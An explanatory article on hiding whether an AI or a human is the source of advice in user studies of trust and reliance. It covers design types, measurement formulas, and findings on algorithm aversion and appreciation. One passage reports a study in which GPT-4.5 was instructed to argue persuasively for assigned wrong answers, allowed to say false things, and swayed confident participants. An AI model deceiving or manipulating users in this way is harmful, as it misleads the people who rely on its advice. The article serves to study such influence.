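# Concealing the machine in user studies of AI trust and reliance

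## What does it mean to conceal the machine in a user study?

User studies of artificial intelligence are experiments in which people work with an AI system, or with something presented as one, while researchers record what they do and ask what they think. Many of these studies examine whether people believe a system's advice and whether they act on it. In much of this research, participants do not know what is really advising them. Researchers may leave the source unnamed, present an AI as a person, or have a person play the part of an AI. They should then tell participants the truth at the end, in a debriefing.

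In two invented examples, one study hides an AI from its participant and the other hides a person. Anna signs up for an online study of general knowledge. She guesses the distance between two cities, and the screen then invites her to discuss her guess with "an advisor". They exchange six messages, and she raises her guess. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, wrote all the advice, but her instructions didn't mention it. Ben tries out what a travel company calls its new AI booking assistant. He types a request and gets a quick, rather stiff reply. A research student in the next room, not an AI, is reading his messages and typing the answers.

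Anna's study uses a blinded-agent design. Participants deal with a real AI, but the researchers present it as a person or give it a neutral label, such as "an advisor", that could describe a human or a machine. Ben's study uses a Wizard of Oz design. Participants believe the system is autonomous, but a hidden person operates some or all of it.

Both cases resemble published studies. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning puzzles with "an advisor" that was in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) collected 2,148 written customer-service conversations from 179 participants who thought they were dealing with an autonomous agent. Human "wizards" wrote all the agent's replies and steered each conversation towards an emotional outcome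 fixed in advance.

Researchers do not need a hidden operator if they can write the advice beforehand. In simulated AI, which is common, they write or script the output and present it as the work of an AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 empirical papers on how well people use AI advice and found that seven simulated the AI. Finally, in a label swap, researchers show all participants the same content but tell some that it came from a human and others that it came from an AI.

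### Three sources and four secrets

These studies are easier to understand if we distinguish the actual, stated and believed sources of the advice. The actual source is who or what produced it. The stated source is who or what the researchers tell participants produced it. The believed source is who or what participants think produced it, whatever they were told.

The actual, stated and believed sources of advice can diverge in ways that researchers do not choose. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a human adviser and others a language model, but called both "an advisor", leaving participants to decide for themselves which they had. Asked afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the model judged that their adviser was an AI, as did 53% of those who had talked to a human.

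Even a true description of the source can mislead participants. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026), an essay on deception in such experiments, discusses a well-known label swap by Logg and colleagues (2019). Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received a figure, such as 163 pounds. Some read that an algorithm had computed it from earlier participants' estimates, and others that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm averaged the estimates. Collins doubts that this avoids deception, because the word "algorithm" suggests something more sophisticated, and that objection seems right.

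People's beliefs about a source affect what they do with its advice. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which participants gave less weight to a chatbot's estimates when its explanations hinted that the advice might be poor.

Researchers can conceal that the source of advice is a machine, as in Anna's case, or that it is not a machine, as in Ben's. They can also conceal how accurate the advice is and what the advisor is trying to do. A single study may conceal several of these things. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants that the advisor was a language model, how often it would be right, or that the researchers had instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, with permission to say false things. The instructions did warn that the advisor "may not always be correct", and the consent form said that the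 study involved some deception.

A study can conceal how accurate an adviser is even when participants know that it is an AI. Collins gives the example of Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who wanted participants to rely heavily on a model's predictions, so they told them it was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it was. The model was right 70.8% of the time over the whole training set, and its advice was right 58.3% of the time in the main part of the experiment, where the researchers had deliberately reversed some predictions. They defended the gap as realistic, since a deployed model may be used on data unlike its training data. Collins replies that it is odd to call it a bias when people follow a system they have been told and shown is reliable, because they are responding sensibly to the evidence.

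An adviser's aims are harder to find out than its error rate. After five conversations, each followed by the correct answer, participants in the study by Jones and colleagues had a fair idea of how often the model had been wrong, but they could not tell why. People whose adviser had been wrong in all of the first four rounds rated two explanations almost equally on a seven-point scale, giving honest error 5.7 and deliberate instruction to mislead 5.9.

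### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source is competent and well meaning, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A widely used definition by Lee and See (2004) adds that the situation must involve uncertainty and vulnerability, so that the person has something to lose if the expectation is mistaken. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the advice, whether or not the person reports trusting its source. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, between a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and actually doing what that party advises.

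Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A clerk may distrust the company's forecasting software and still use it every day because there is no alternative. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI. They thought the experts were more knowledgeable, but found the AI socially easier to turn to. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments, some of which found a strong relation between what people said about a machine and how they used it, while others found large gaps.

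Studies in this field do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Jones and colleagues write that participants trusted the language model more than human advisers, 83% against 65%, but these figures are the shares of cases in which participants ended up agreeing with the adviser, which is a measure of reliance. Love and colleagues likewise treat a shift towards the machine's recommendation as a measure of trust. A study with "trust" in its title may therefore have measured reliance, so it helps to check what it recorded.

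### Measuring how far people follow advice

Most measurements of reliance use the judge-advisor task, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, according to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. The "judge" is the participant. A round runs as follows:

1. The participant sees a question and gives a first answer, often with a rating of confidence.
2. The participant receives advice.
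3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as before.
4. In some studies, the researchers then reveal the correct answer or pay a bonus for accuracy.

Love and colleagues, for instance, showed 89 people a rectangle of moving orange and blue dots and asked for the proportion of each colour. Participants marked their estimate on a slider, saw a bot's recommendation on a second slider, and then marked their own again. After each round they saw the true proportion, which let them learn how good the bot was.

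The task makes concealment easy because the advice may be only a number, which researchers can attribute to almost any source, or to none. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants rated how trustworthy a face looked and then read what "the advice" was, out of 100. The advice was the average rating of 199 people in an earlier study, but participants had no way of knowing that.

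When answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the revised estimate covers:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Anna first guesses 600 km, the advisor suggests 800 km, and she settles on 660 km. She has moved 60 km out of a possible 200, so the weight of advice is 60 / 200 = 0.3. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

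Anna's 0.3 is typical. People generally give their own estimate too much weight. When two estimates are independent and equally good, their average tends to beat either one, so the advice should get a weight of about 0.5. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. None of the other features of people or tasks that they examined independently predicted the overall weight. A few words about the source can therefore change the result of a concealed-machine study.

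*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes some awkward properties of the measure. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. If the advisor had suggested 602 km and Anna had moved to 610, her weight of advice would be 5. It is negative when someone moves away from the advice. Researchers often adjust such values by hand. The analysis in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reset all values above 1 to 1, a common practice, and ignored the direction of the change, so a step away from the advice would have counted the same as a step towards it.

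A mean weight can also hide how people use advice. Love and colleagues point out that a person who ignores the advice in 70% of rounds and adopts it completely in the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever combining the advice with their own estimate. In their experiment, though, combining the two was the most common pattern.

Many questions have only two possible answers, so people can't move partway toward the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. The simplest measure for such tasks is the switching rate, the share of cases in which people change to the adviser's answer after first giving a different one. It is better than counting how often the final answer matches the advice, since the person and the adviser may have agreed from the start.

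A switching rate means little without a baseline, because unsure people change their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues set the expected rate of chance switching at (1 − c) / 2, where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time by chance, and someone fully certain never would. In their first experiment, participants felt unsure about the decisive question and switched 79% of the time, against a baseline of 40%. A later experiment used questions that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence. Those who conversed with the model switched 42% of the time, against a baseline below 3%, so the lower rate arguably shows stronger persuasion.

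None of these measures shows whether following the advice was a good idea. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis describe a now common way to score appropriate reliance, which counts only cases where the person and the adviser initially disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was initially wrong switches to the adviser's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was initially right keeps their answer despite the adviser's wrong advice.

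A participant might see ten cases where the advice corrects their wrong answer and ten where it contradicts their right one. If they accept eight of the ten corrections but reject only three of the ten mistakes, their scores are 0.8 and 0.3. This person looks like an enthusiastic user of advice, having switched in 15 of 20 cases, but has gone from 10 correct answers to only 11.

Even this scoring can count a reasonable decision as over-reliance. In the experiment with confident participants, the model always argued for a wrong answer in the last round. Among people who had conversed with it and seen the correct answer after each round, those whose model had been right four times in a row followed its wrong advice 67% of the time, compared with 21% for those whose model had always been wrong. Case by case, the 67% is over-reliance, but those participants had reasonably judged the model by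 its record, as one would want them to do with an honest adviser.

### Why researchers conceal the source

One reason to conceal the machine is to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of knowing who gave it. A language model and a human adviser differ in their arguments, speed and fluency as well as their identity, so if participants know which is which, any of these could explain a difference in reliance. Calling both "an advisor" is meant to remove the label from the comparison. A label swap instead keeps the content fixed and varies only the label.

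Concealment can also keep participants from working out what the researchers hope to find. The psychologist Martin Orne studied the cues that reveal this, which are known as demand characteristics. The International Society of Hypnosis cites his warning that laboratory findings do not automatically apply outside the laboratory.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study's design justifies concluding that what the researchers varied caused the difference they measured. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, tasks and settings, such as everyday use of a product that its users know to be an AI. Concealment often improves internal validity but reduces external validity, by an amount that depends on the design.

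Researchers also conceal the machine to control errors. With a script, they can decide when the AI makes mistakes, which they can't do with a real model. Collins quotes Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who studied how people use AI advice on replacing ingredients in a meal. They chose a simulated AI that picked out the ingredient richest in carbohydrates 75% of the time because they wanted control over "the type and prevalence of error".

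The oldest reason for concealment is that the system does not exist yet. Around 1980, researchers at IBM wanted to know how people would use a typewriter that took dictation, which no computer of the time could do well. In *The Wizard of Oz*, Green and Wei-Haas (1985) recount that participants spoke into a microphone while a skilled typist in another room typed what they said. The words appeared one by one on the participants' screen, and they could erase the last word by saying "nuts".

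J. F. Kelley named the Wizard of Oz method while he was a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. Colleagues in his laboratory had thought of the idea by 1975 and called it the "experimenter in the loop" technique. According to Green and Wei-Haas, the new name probably arose at a seminar, where someone asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter. Kelley answered that the same thing happened to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, where the imposing wizard turns out to be a man working controls behind a curtain. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, dates the name to around 1980 and adds that a real curtain hid him from the participants. He also gave "OZ" an official expansion, "Offline Zero", but dropped it after people laughed at it.

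Kelley was building a calendar program that could understand typed English. At first he interpreted every request himself, out of sight, and used what people typed to extend the program's dictionary and grammar. As the program improved he stepped in less, until it ran alone. After 16 trials it recognised more than 90% of what people typed. He applies the name to sessions whether or not participants know about the operator, and hopes that experimenters who kept the operator secret always told participants in the debriefing.

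## What does each design measure, and when does that match deployment?

Anna took advice from an AI that, as far as she knew, could have been a person, and Ben dealt with a person he believed to be an AI. Most users of AI products, however, deal with an AI and know it. Some notation helps show when results from people like Anna and Ben also hold for those users.

Let Y(a, s) be the average outcome when the actual source is a and the stated source is s. The outcome could be a trust rating, or the share of cases in which people follow advice. Capital H and M stand for a human and a machine as the actual source, and small h and m for the same two as the stated source. Y(M,h), for example, is the average among people who read a machine's advice under a human label. There are four combinations:

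| | Human label (h) | Machine label (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human source (H) | Y(H,h): an ordinary human adviser | Y(H,m): a Wizard of Oz study or simulated AI |
| Machine source (M) | Y(M,h): an AI passing as a person | Y(M,m): an openly labelled AI |

The deployment contrast, D, compares the two honest combinations, an AI known to be an AI and a human known to be human:

D = Y(M,m) − Y(H,h)

The blinded contrast, B, keeps the human label and changes only who produces the advice:

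B = Y(M,h) − Y(H,h)

The Wizard contrast, W, keeps the human source and changes only the label:

W = Y(H,m) − Y(H,h)

We also need the interaction, I, which is zero when the label has the same effect on a machine's advice as on a human's:

I = Y(M,m) − Y(H,m) − Y(M,h) + Y(H,h)

To get from an ordinary human adviser to an openly labelled AI, we have to change both the source and the label. If we replace the human with a machine but keep the human label, the average changes by B. If we then correct the label, it changes by Y(M,m) − Y(M,h). That is the effect of the label on a machine's advice, whereas W is its effect on a human's. The gap between the two label effects is

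[Y(M,m) − Y(M,h)] − [Y(H,m) − Y(H,h)]

which is I with its terms in a different order. Correcting the label therefore adds W + I, and so

D = B + W + I

B can stand in for D when W + I = 0, that is, when people respond to the machine's advice the same way under either label. W can stand in for D when B + I = 0, that is, when people who believe they are using a machine respond to the hidden human as they would to the real system. The human must therefore imitate the system well, including its mistakes.

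If the interaction is zero, D = B + W. Even then, neither contrast can substitute for D, because a researcher who has measured only B still doesn't know W.

Medical researchers use the same grid to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of expecting one. In the balanced placebo design, participants receive either a drug or a placebo, and researchers tell them, truly or falsely, which it is. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out that researchers deceive participants in two of the four groups. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, used the design to test whether the two effects add up, an assumption behind ordinary drug trials. They injected salt solution into the jaw muscles of 48 volunteers to cause pain, with or without a local anaesthetic, and expected the combined effect to be smaller than the sum of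 the two, which would make I negative. In studies of AI advice, the two deceptive groups are Y(M,h) and Y(H,m), and researchers need neither to measure only D.

### Chatbot and physician answers to patients

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that physicians had already answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public. In December 2022, they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which had been released weeks earlier. They removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from the answers. Health professionals then rated each pair of answers, labelled only "response 1" and "response 2".

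The raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. On a five-point scale, they gave its answers 3.65 for empathy and 4.13 for quality, compared with 2.15 and 3.26 for the physicians' answers. The raters were coauthors of the paper, which may have influenced them. Length may have mattered too, since the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, although raters still preferred the chatbot 62% of the time when the physician's answer was among the longest quarter. Because this was a blinded comparison by professionals, it did not measure how patients would react to such answers if they knew who had written them.

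Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 of these questions to test all four combinations of actual and stated author, each being either the chatbot or the physician. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer on several scales from 1 to 5.

The average trust ratings were 3.58 for chatbot answers labelled as such, Y(M,m), and 3.12 for physician answers labelled as such, Y(H,h). Chatbot answers under a physician label, Y(M,h), scored 3.94, and physician answers under a chatbot label, Y(H,m), scored 2.76. So:

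- B = 3.94 − 3.12 = 0.82
- W = 2.76 − 3.12 = −0.36
- I = 3.58 − 2.76 − 3.94 + 3.12 = 0
- D = 3.58 − 3.12 = 0.46

Participants trusted the chatbot's answers more even when they knew the source, but only by 0.46 points. Researchers who had only tested the chatbot under a physician label would have reported a lead of 0.82 points, nearly double. Researchers who had used physicians to play the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that people trust a chatbot's answers less than a physician's, because the answers labeled as the chatbot's would have read like those of a busy volunteer on a forum.

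The interaction for trust is zero, so the chatbot label lowered trust by 0.36 points regardless of who wrote the answer. Using B to estimate D therefore still gives an error of 0.36 points.

For empathy, the four averages are 3.30 for Y(M,m), 2.33 for Y(H,m), 2.58 for Y(H,h) and 3.65 for Y(M,h). The interaction is −0.10, because the chatbot label cost the chatbot's answers 0.35 points and the physicians' answers 0.25. The same calculation for all five ratings gives:

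| Rating | B | W | I | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.82 | −0.36 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Empathy | 1.07 | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.72 |
| Quality of information | 0.97 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.72 |
| Wanting a doctor to respond like this | 1.07 | −0.19 | −0.22 | 0.66 |
| How good the response was | 1.10 | −0.17 | −0.22 | 0.71 |

B is too high on every row. It exceeds D by about a third for quality of information and by more than three quarters for trust, the result that concealment distorted most. None of the interactions was statistically significant, but interaction tests need large samples and could easily have missed effects of this size.

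These figures come from people who read a single written answer to somebody else's question. They did not act on the advice or judge whether it was medically correct. Ruben and colleagues stress that anonymous volunteers on a forum probably don't write as they would to their own patients. A better human comparison would raise Y(H,h) and lower both B and D. The chatbot wrote its answers in 2022 and is now out of date.

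### Who was left in the analysis

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analysed only 1,454. To be included, participants had to pass an attention check, summarise the patient's question accurately and correctly name the stated author of the answer. The remaining groups were very uneven:

| | Physician label | Chatbot label |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer | 503 | 230 |
| Chatbot's answer | 475 | 246 |

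Almost equal numbers of people read a physician's answer (733) and a chatbot's (721), but about twice as many saw the physician label (978) as the chatbot label (476). Either the researchers assigned people to the labels in roughly that ratio, or the checks removed many more people from the chatbot label. The paper describes random assignment to four conditions but doesn't report how many people were assigned to each or how many failed each check, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

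Exclusion seems the more likely explanation. If the four groups started out equal, about 1,242 people saw each label, and the checks kept 79% of those with the physician label but only 38% of those with the chatbot label. The attention check and the summary should have affected both labels about equally, so the gap probably came from the question about the author. The instructions had mentioned a forum called AskDocs, so someone who skimmed past the label would probably have guessed "physician", which was correct only in the two groups with that label.

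If so, the physician-label groups contain careless readers who guessed correctly, while the chatbot-label groups contain mostly people who had noticed the label. W and D both compare people across labels, so part of each difference may come from who remained in each group. B is less vulnerable to this problem because both of its groups had the same label and ended up about the same size. The check also tested only whether participants remembered the stated source, and some who did may not have believed it.

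The averages are also less reliable than the total of 1,454 participants might suggest. Judging by the paper's statistics, the researchers appear to have analysed the average rating for each question rather than individual ratings. With 65 questions and four combinations, each average is based on about five or six people, and on fewer than four under the chatbot label.

### When the label matters more than the content

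In the medical example, W was smaller than B and had the opposite sign, but neither holds in general. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Participants then saw an answer from either a person or an AI trained on earlier participants' judgements, and could change their own. The researchers labelled each source truthfully for one group and falsely for another, with 50 people in each of the four groups.

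When the other answer disagreed with theirs, participants changed their minds in the following shares of cases:

- 32.72% for an AI labelled as an AI
- 11.27% for a human labelled as a human
- 16.84% for an AI labelled as a human
- 31.84% for a human labelled as an AI

D is therefore 21.45 percentage points, B is 5.57, W is 20.57 and I is −4.69. A Wizard of Oz study would have given an estimate close to D, and a blinded study about a quarter of D. One likely reason is that the advice was a single choice between happy and sad, so participants had little to judge it by except its supposed source. A 200-word medical answer gives readers much more content to judge.

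The experiment mainly tested, however, whether participants picked up the AI's bias. The AI called about 65% of the sets of faces sad, although only half were. Over 300 rounds, participants' own first answers, given before they saw the other answer, shifted towards "sad". The shift from their earlier baseline was 6.4 points with an AI labelled as an AI, 3.85 with an AI labelled as a human, 2.49 with a human labelled as an AI and 0.85 with a human labelled as a human. On this measure, D is 5.55, B is 3.00, W is 1.64 and I is 0.91. B is now closer to D than W is, but neither is close enough to replace it.

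Even with the same participants, task and labels, which contrast is the better substitute depends on the outcome measured. We can therefore call a design a good guide to deployment only for a particular outcome. We should also treat the exact figures with some caution, because the groups were small and the researchers recruited them separately.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether we measure effects as differences or as ratios. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical studies, distinguishes the two. In the trust ratings collected by Ruben and colleagues, the chatbot label lowered trust by 0.36 points for both the physicians' and the chatbot's answers, so I is zero. As a proportion, though, trust fell by 12% for the physicians' answers and 9% for the chatbot's. The formula D = B + W + I uses differences, so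 an interaction reported in ratios is not the I in the formula.

### Studies that use a neutral label

Many blinded-agent studies, including Anna's, give the source a neutral label rather than a false one. They compare Y(M,n) with Y(H,n), where n is the neutral label. The result matches D only if revealing the true source would change both averages by the same amount.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared ratings with and without labels. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences and rated how compassionate the replies were, some written by GPT-4 and some by people. About half the participants saw no labels, and the rest saw accurate ones. In one experiment, the human writers had been chosen for their compassionate replies, and GPT-4's lead was 0.65 points without labels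 and 0.27 with them. In another, the writers were trained crisis-line volunteers, and the lead was 0.83 without labels and 0.38 with them. GPT-4 stayed ahead in both experiments, but its lead was more than twice as large without labels.

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that messages written by an AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people. But according to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary of that work, recipients felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate, so D was about zero even though the AI's messages had a real advantage.

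A neutral label leaves it unclear whom participants imagine as the source. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University Health System in late 2023 (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025). Respondents read replies to three imagined messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, and the survey attributed them to a human, an AI or nobody.

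On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for the AI's replies, and 0.13 points lower under an AI label than under a human one. The researchers found no interaction, so D is roughly 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17, again much smaller than B. Respondents rated unlabeled replies about as highly as those labeled human. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assumed a human author unless told otherwise.

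That assumption is unreliable. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice on medicines, and its evaluators recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers as AI-written. In the study by Jones and colleagues, most of the students who talked to a hidden GPT-4.5 also judged it to be an AI. Some audiences may take a neutral label to mean a human, while others take it to mean a machine. Researchers who use one need to check how their participants interpret it, or they won't know which contrast they have measured.

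### What the blinded contrast is good for

B is still the right measure when people will mistake the AI for a person. Suppose a forum account posts chatbot answers under a doctor's name. Its readers' reactions correspond to Y(M,h), and B measures how they differ from reactions to a real doctor. D would understate the chatbot's advantage, because it includes the effect of a disclosure that these readers never get.

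B is also useful for judging the content itself. A developer who wants to know whether a model writes clearer or kinder replies than a clinician has good reason to remove the effect of the label. Much of the evidence on AI and empathy comes from studies that do this. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, covers eight studies that measured empathy, most of which found the AI's answers at least as empathetic as the physicians'. In one of them, by Armbruster and colleagues (2024), 64 patients who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 for empathy and expert physicians' answers 2.70. The gap is good evidence about the writing, but it does not measure the advantage that an openly labelled chatbot would have with patients.

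B also cannot help a hospital decide whether to disclose its use of AI. The effect of disclosure for the machine's messages is Y(M,m) − Y(M,h), or W + I, and B contains neither term. A label swap on machine-written text measures this effect directly. A label swap on human-written text measures W alone, which equals W + I only if I is zero. In the experiment with faces, changing the label from human to AI raised the rate of changed answers by 20.57 points when the source was human but by 15.88 when it was an AI.

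Users often choose their source, but the grid does not cover that choice because Y(a, s) describes people whom researchers have assigned to one. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) finds that people can rate one source higher and choose the other, so even an accurate D would not predict how many patients would pick the chatbot.

Real systems may also mix the sources. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials of AI-drafted replies, clinicians needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. The source is then neither H nor M, and reactions to it may not fall halfway between the two. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled "human + AI" as less empathic and less reliable than advice labelled "human", with no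 detectable difference from advice labelled "AI".

### One group gives a level

B, W and D are all differences, so each needs at least two groups. A study in which everyone sees the same source under the same label has only one group, so it estimates a single Y, which is a level. Glickman and Sharot's figure of 32.72% for an openly labelled AI is a level. Someone who knew only that number might conclude that people are easily swayed by AI.

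Whether that is right depends on the comparison. In a separate experiment without any adviser, people changed 3.97% of their answers, so the AI's disagreement seems to have had a large effect. The AI was also almost three times as influential as a human labelled as a human, at 11.27%. But a human labelled as an AI reached 31.84%, which leaves less than one percentage point for anything the AI itself did differently. The 32.72% is consistent with all three comparisons, so a study with only one arm can't distinguish between them.

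Researchers sometimes need only a level. A safety team does not need a human comparison to find out whether more than one user in twenty follows a dangerous instruction from its product. But the study must use the combination that users will meet, which for an openly labelled product is Y(M,m). Other one-arm studies do not aim to estimate an effect. Labat and colleagues, for example, used hidden operators to collect emotional customer-service conversations.

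When researchers use the level from a Wizard of Oz study to forecast the finished system, they have measured Y(H,m) but want Y(M,m), which differs by B + I. For the medical answers, the forecast for trust would have been 2.76, when the real figure was 3.58. For the faces, it would have been 31.84%, when the real figure was 32.72%. The forecast can also be too high, if the hidden human is better at the job than the machine that eventually replaces them.

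## Do people follow a machine's advice less or more than a person's?

A machine label lowered people's trust in the medical answers that Ruben and colleagues tested, but it made people more likely to change their minds in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. Researchers call the first pattern algorithm aversion, which means preferring or following a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. They call the second algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when its stated source is an algorithm than when it is a person. "Algorithm" here can mean anything from a simple formula to a modern AI system.

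If people reliably showed one of these patterns, researchers who had hidden an AI could adjust their results by a standard amount to predict how people would respond to the same system if they knew it was an AI.

The belief that people distrust algorithms predates the experiments that tested it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and concluded that statistical formulas outperformed human judges. A later review of 136 studies found that the formulas' average advantage was 10%. Clinical psychologists were hostile to the idea, but for decades the evidence that people resisted formulas was mostly anecdotal.

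### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the phenomenon and tested one possible cause. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read about past applicants' test scores, essays and work experience, and predicted where each had ranked in the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. The instructions said the admissions office had created the model, but the researchers had built it.

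One group first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each student had done. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own, with the same feedback. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

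Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened in the three other studies that varied what participants saw. In two of these, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

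Of the people who saw both forecasters across the five studies, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. In the fourth, the smaller airline study, the difference was not statistically significant.

Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it, but many still did. In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Of those who had not seen it perform, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

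One proposed explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with about 2.6 for those who had. People's confidence in their own forecasts was about the same whether or not they had seen their own errors.

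Another measure from the same paper makes the contrast look smaller. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. Those who had seen only the model's results expected it to get 15, and those who had seen only their own expected to get 8. Both expectations were about half as high with experience but still too high, since the model actually got about 6 right and people got about 2. Some of the lost confidence in the model may therefore have been a reasonable correction of very high expectations.

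### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied how people use advice before they have seen any errors. In their first experiment, the label swap with the photograph, the advice was one pound off the person's true weight. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when the label mentioned an algorithm and 0.30 when it mentioned only other people.

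The gap also appeared in tasks that seem less suited to calculation. When participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs, the average weights were 0.37 for the algorithm label and 0.21 for the human label. When they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26.

These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers the materials from the attraction experiment and offered a chance of a $100 prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected the human label to raise the weight of advice by 0.14, but the label had lowered it by about 0.12. Some businesses seem to share this expectation. The clothing company Stitch Fix chooses clothes using both algorithms and human judgement, but puts a personal note from a stylist in every box.

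Another experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in American national security. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date. The online participants again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's. The two groups differed in many ways besides expertise, so the experiment can't show that expertise was the reason. But it suggests that results from an online panel may not hold for doctors or analysts using an AI at work.

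Appreciation in this sense means only that people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human adviser as one person chosen at random and the algorithm as based on 314 people's estimates. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the single person and 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but underweighted its advice by much more than the person's.

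### What readers picture when they read "algorithm"

As in the photograph experiment, the advice about songs and attraction was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so both labels were technically true.

Collins's objection to the word "algorithm" is strongest for the attraction experiment. Some participants read that 48 people had estimated how a fictional woman, Julia, would rate a man in a photograph. Others read that an algorithm had estimated this from Julia's perspective. Collins says he would have imagined a program that analysed the written description of Julia. He accepts that fewer people would have thought of this in 2019, before ChatGPT, but asks what they imagined instead.

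Logg and colleagues had asked 226 people what an algorithm was. The largest group, 42%, described mathematics, equations or calculations, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Logg and colleagues take this as evidence that participants understood the word. But people can define "algorithm" correctly and still be wrong about what a particular algorithm did, so the survey does not rebut Collins's objection.

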